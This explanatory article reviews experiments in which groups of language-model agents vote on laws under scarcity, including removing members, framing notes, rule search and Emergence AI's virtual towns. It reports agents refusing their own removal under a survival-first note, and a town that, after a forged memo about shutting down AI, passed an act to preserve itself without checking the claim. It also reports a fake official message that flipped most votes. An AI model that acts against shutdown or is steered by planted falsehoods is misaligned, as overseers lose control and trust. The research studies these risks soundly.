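Rehm also tested how a short note at the top of the instructions changes votes. The law, which would remove one agent, stayed the same apart from that agent's name. The 5,760 ballots covered the three levels of scarcity and voters with and without extended reasoning.

| Note | Approve removing another agent | Approve own removal | Approve own removal, fatal scarcity |
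|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent won't survive for long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires a proven offence and a warning | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves therefore depended on the note. Under fatal scarcity, nine in ten accepted their own removal with one note, and hardly any did with another. Besides describing an attitude, the note on duty praised hard decisions to remove members and promised that the community's survival would be their reward. Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

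He finds it surprising that a rule about procedure deterred agents more than the likely death of a colleague. But the procedural note made the removal illegal, because nobody had documented an offence or given a warning, so agents that voted no were applying the rule they had been given. More than a fifth of the agents approved the removal anyway.

False information can be as effective as an appeal to duty. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would change the votes of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, when fish were plentiful. He selected a fake official correction claiming that fish were desperately scarce, that the agent had agreed to go and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. Whoever writes a ballot's summary or the accompanying briefing could have more influence than any single voter.

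### Reasoning, a reserve and a dictator

Rehm then changed the fatal version in three ways to see what would save the group:

| Fatal version with laws | Successful runs | Removal laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 |
| Majority vote with 100 units in the treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 |
| One agent decides alone | 15.0% | 32 of 32 |

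Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 successes in 40 runs, but in different ways. With reasoning, all 11 successful groups survived by removing members. The agents proposed only a few more removal laws but passed many more. Among the five models for which Rehm could match votes one to one, reasoning also changed 106 votes from no to yes and 24 from yes to no on the fixed ballots under fatal scarcity.

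The effect of reasoning varied by model. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed no removal laws without reasoning, passed 29 of the 47 with it. Qwen 3.5 Flash did much worse with reasoning, and its average run fell from 10.4 rounds to 2.8. Mistral Large 3 could not use the reasoning mode.

The treasury made it unnecessary to sacrifice a member. When the lake is down to 56 fish, five agents fall 7 short each round, so the treasury's 100 units would cover the shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the game. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out, and five of the eight models never succeeded even with the treasury. A material reserve may therefore be an easier solution to a shortage than settling the ethical question of whom to expel, provided the agents can organise its use.

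With a dictator, one agent could enact any valid law without the others' consent, and the software didn't let that agent remove itself. Even so, only six runs succeeded, four of them with Qwen 3.5 122B. The difference from majority voting isn't statistically significant (p = .062). Dictators still had to write a suitable law in time, and they enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did (3.3 compared with 3.7).

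The timing of the first removal may matter a great deal. All seven runs that removed a member within the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. The samples are small, and groups that acted early may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares letting agents vote on their rules with using a search to find the rules before the agents start. In the search, a language model drafts variations on a list of rules, a simulation scores each list, and the best lists become the starting point for further variations. After 30 steps, the designers give the finished list to the agents, who can't change it.

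The voting groups start with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent may propose up to two amendments, which are decided by majority vote without debate. A third set of groups has no rules at all. Every group consists of six agents running on the model GPT-OSS-120B and plays one of three games: gathering materials on a grid, contributing to a common fund, or trading.

The score is S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C. P measures productivity, V is the share of agents that survive, and C measures conflict, such as theft on the grid. Each figure below is an average of ten runs. (The averages for the grid and for trading follow from the individual results.)

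| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Common fund | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The search clearly outperformed voting in the first two games, but the differences in trading could easily be due to chance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps much in trading, because a good offer depends on what the other side privately wants. The search also had an advantage because it directly optimized the score the researchers used to judge both methods, while the voters never saw the formula for that score.

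The common fund shows the weakness of a fixed rule. As in the earlier game of this kind, the software multiplies contributions, here by 1.5, and shares them equally. The search's main rule was to contribute all 10 tokens every round. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without repeating the search:

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
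| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier is 0.75, the group loses a quarter of the value of every token contributed. Agents with the rules found by the search kept contributing and did worse than agents with no rules. The voters knew the current multiplier and could write rules to suit it. The 180 runs in the two sets of experiments therefore show the harm in leaving a rule unchanged when conditions change, which a designer could avoid by searching again.

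The figures for a multiplier of 1 call for some caution. Contributing neither creates nor destroys wealth at that multiplier, yet the three kinds of group still scored differently, so something besides contributions must have affected the scores.

In all these groups, an overseer eliminated the weakest agent every ten turns, and the agents could not vote to stop it. In the common-fund game, the weakest agent was the poorest. Four of the six agents had been eliminated by the end of that game whatever the rules, so V was the same for every group. An agent that contributed while others held back became poorer than they were and moved closer to elimination. This gave agents a reason to hold back beyond the usual temptation to free-ride, so groups without an overseer might vote for different rules.

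### Penalties that nobody carries out

In the common-fund game, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The search found a rule that agents should use this penalty against anyone who contributed less than the full amount. Niranjani and colleagues report that none of the 30 voting groups in the main comparison proposed such a rule, and they think this difference explains much of the search's advantage.

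The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it sounds. Only the ten groups in the common-fund game could pay to punish. Agents on the grid could attack one another, and traders could do neither. The published breakdown covers only the rules that groups adopted, not every rule proposed. The researchers recorded no spending on punishment in any run of the common-fund game, even under the search's rules. The threat of punishment may have made agents comply, but they may also have contributed 10 tokens because their instructions told them to.

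Twenty-nine of the 30 voting groups adopted penalties, such as a 5 per cent cut in the share of resources for agents that contributed too little. These penalties relied on an overseer or the software to impose them, but neither did. The agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. But Rehm's agents wrote hundreds of laws to expel members, so agents aren't always reluctant to propose harsh measures. A better explanation may be that, as in the berry game, whoever punishes bears the loss alone. Falling behind is especially dangerous here because the poorest agent faces elimination. Voters lose nothing when the software imposes a penalty, so it is natural for them to vote for one.

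Laws written as code avoid most of this difficulty, because agents can pass only what the simulation can carry out. Even so, one of Rehm's groups enacted a welfare law that could never work. It topped up poor agents' savings without taking the money from the treasury. The trial run didn't reveal the fault because no agent was poor enough to qualify. Once the law was in force, the software would cancel the payments whenever an agent qualified.

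### Towns where change needs 70 per cent

Both of these studies used simple majorities. The virtual towns in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a company report from May 2026, need wider agreement to change their rules. Ten agents lived in each of five towns for up to about two weeks. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. According to the company's technical paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), agents draft proposals at the town hall, and a proposal passes if 70 per cent of the eligible agents present approve it. An approved proposal can add a rule, share out resources, punish an agent or permanently delete one.

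The agents in the town running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, about six per proposal, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. In the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns, the share was between 55 and 85 per cent. Emergence AI suspects that the Claude agents were approving proposals automatically. That is possible, but they may instead have settled their differences before voting, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

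A higher threshold protects individual agents, but it can block laws that the group needs. The law that removed four of Rehm's agents passed by three votes to two, and so did a deferred removal law in another run, which finished without any agents starving. Neither would have passed in Emergence AI's towns, where the 70 per cent threshold would require four votes in a group of five. Yet agents there sometimes voted against themselves. Emergence AI reports that one, called Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after relationships and government in its town had broken down.

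It also matters whether the 70 per cent is a share of all residents or only of those present. If five of ten residents are at the town hall, four of them can change the rules for everyone. In a later experiment with eight towns, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, constitutional amendments needed votes from 70 per cent of all living agents, so a full town of ten needed seven votes.

In the first experiment, the agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast passed many laws that nobody followed, and their town collapsed after about four days, according to heise online's *Research simulation*. Unlike Rehm's agents, these agents could ignore a written rule.

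Requiring seven votes out of ten instead of six also offers little protection when all the voters believe the same falsehood. On the tenth day of the later experiment, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, which said that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. Inc. Russia reports that no town checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash passed an act to preserve its legacy. Over the next five days it approved several more constitutional amendments, including one that abolished its central bank. The researchers ran each town only once, so they can't say how often agents would react this way.
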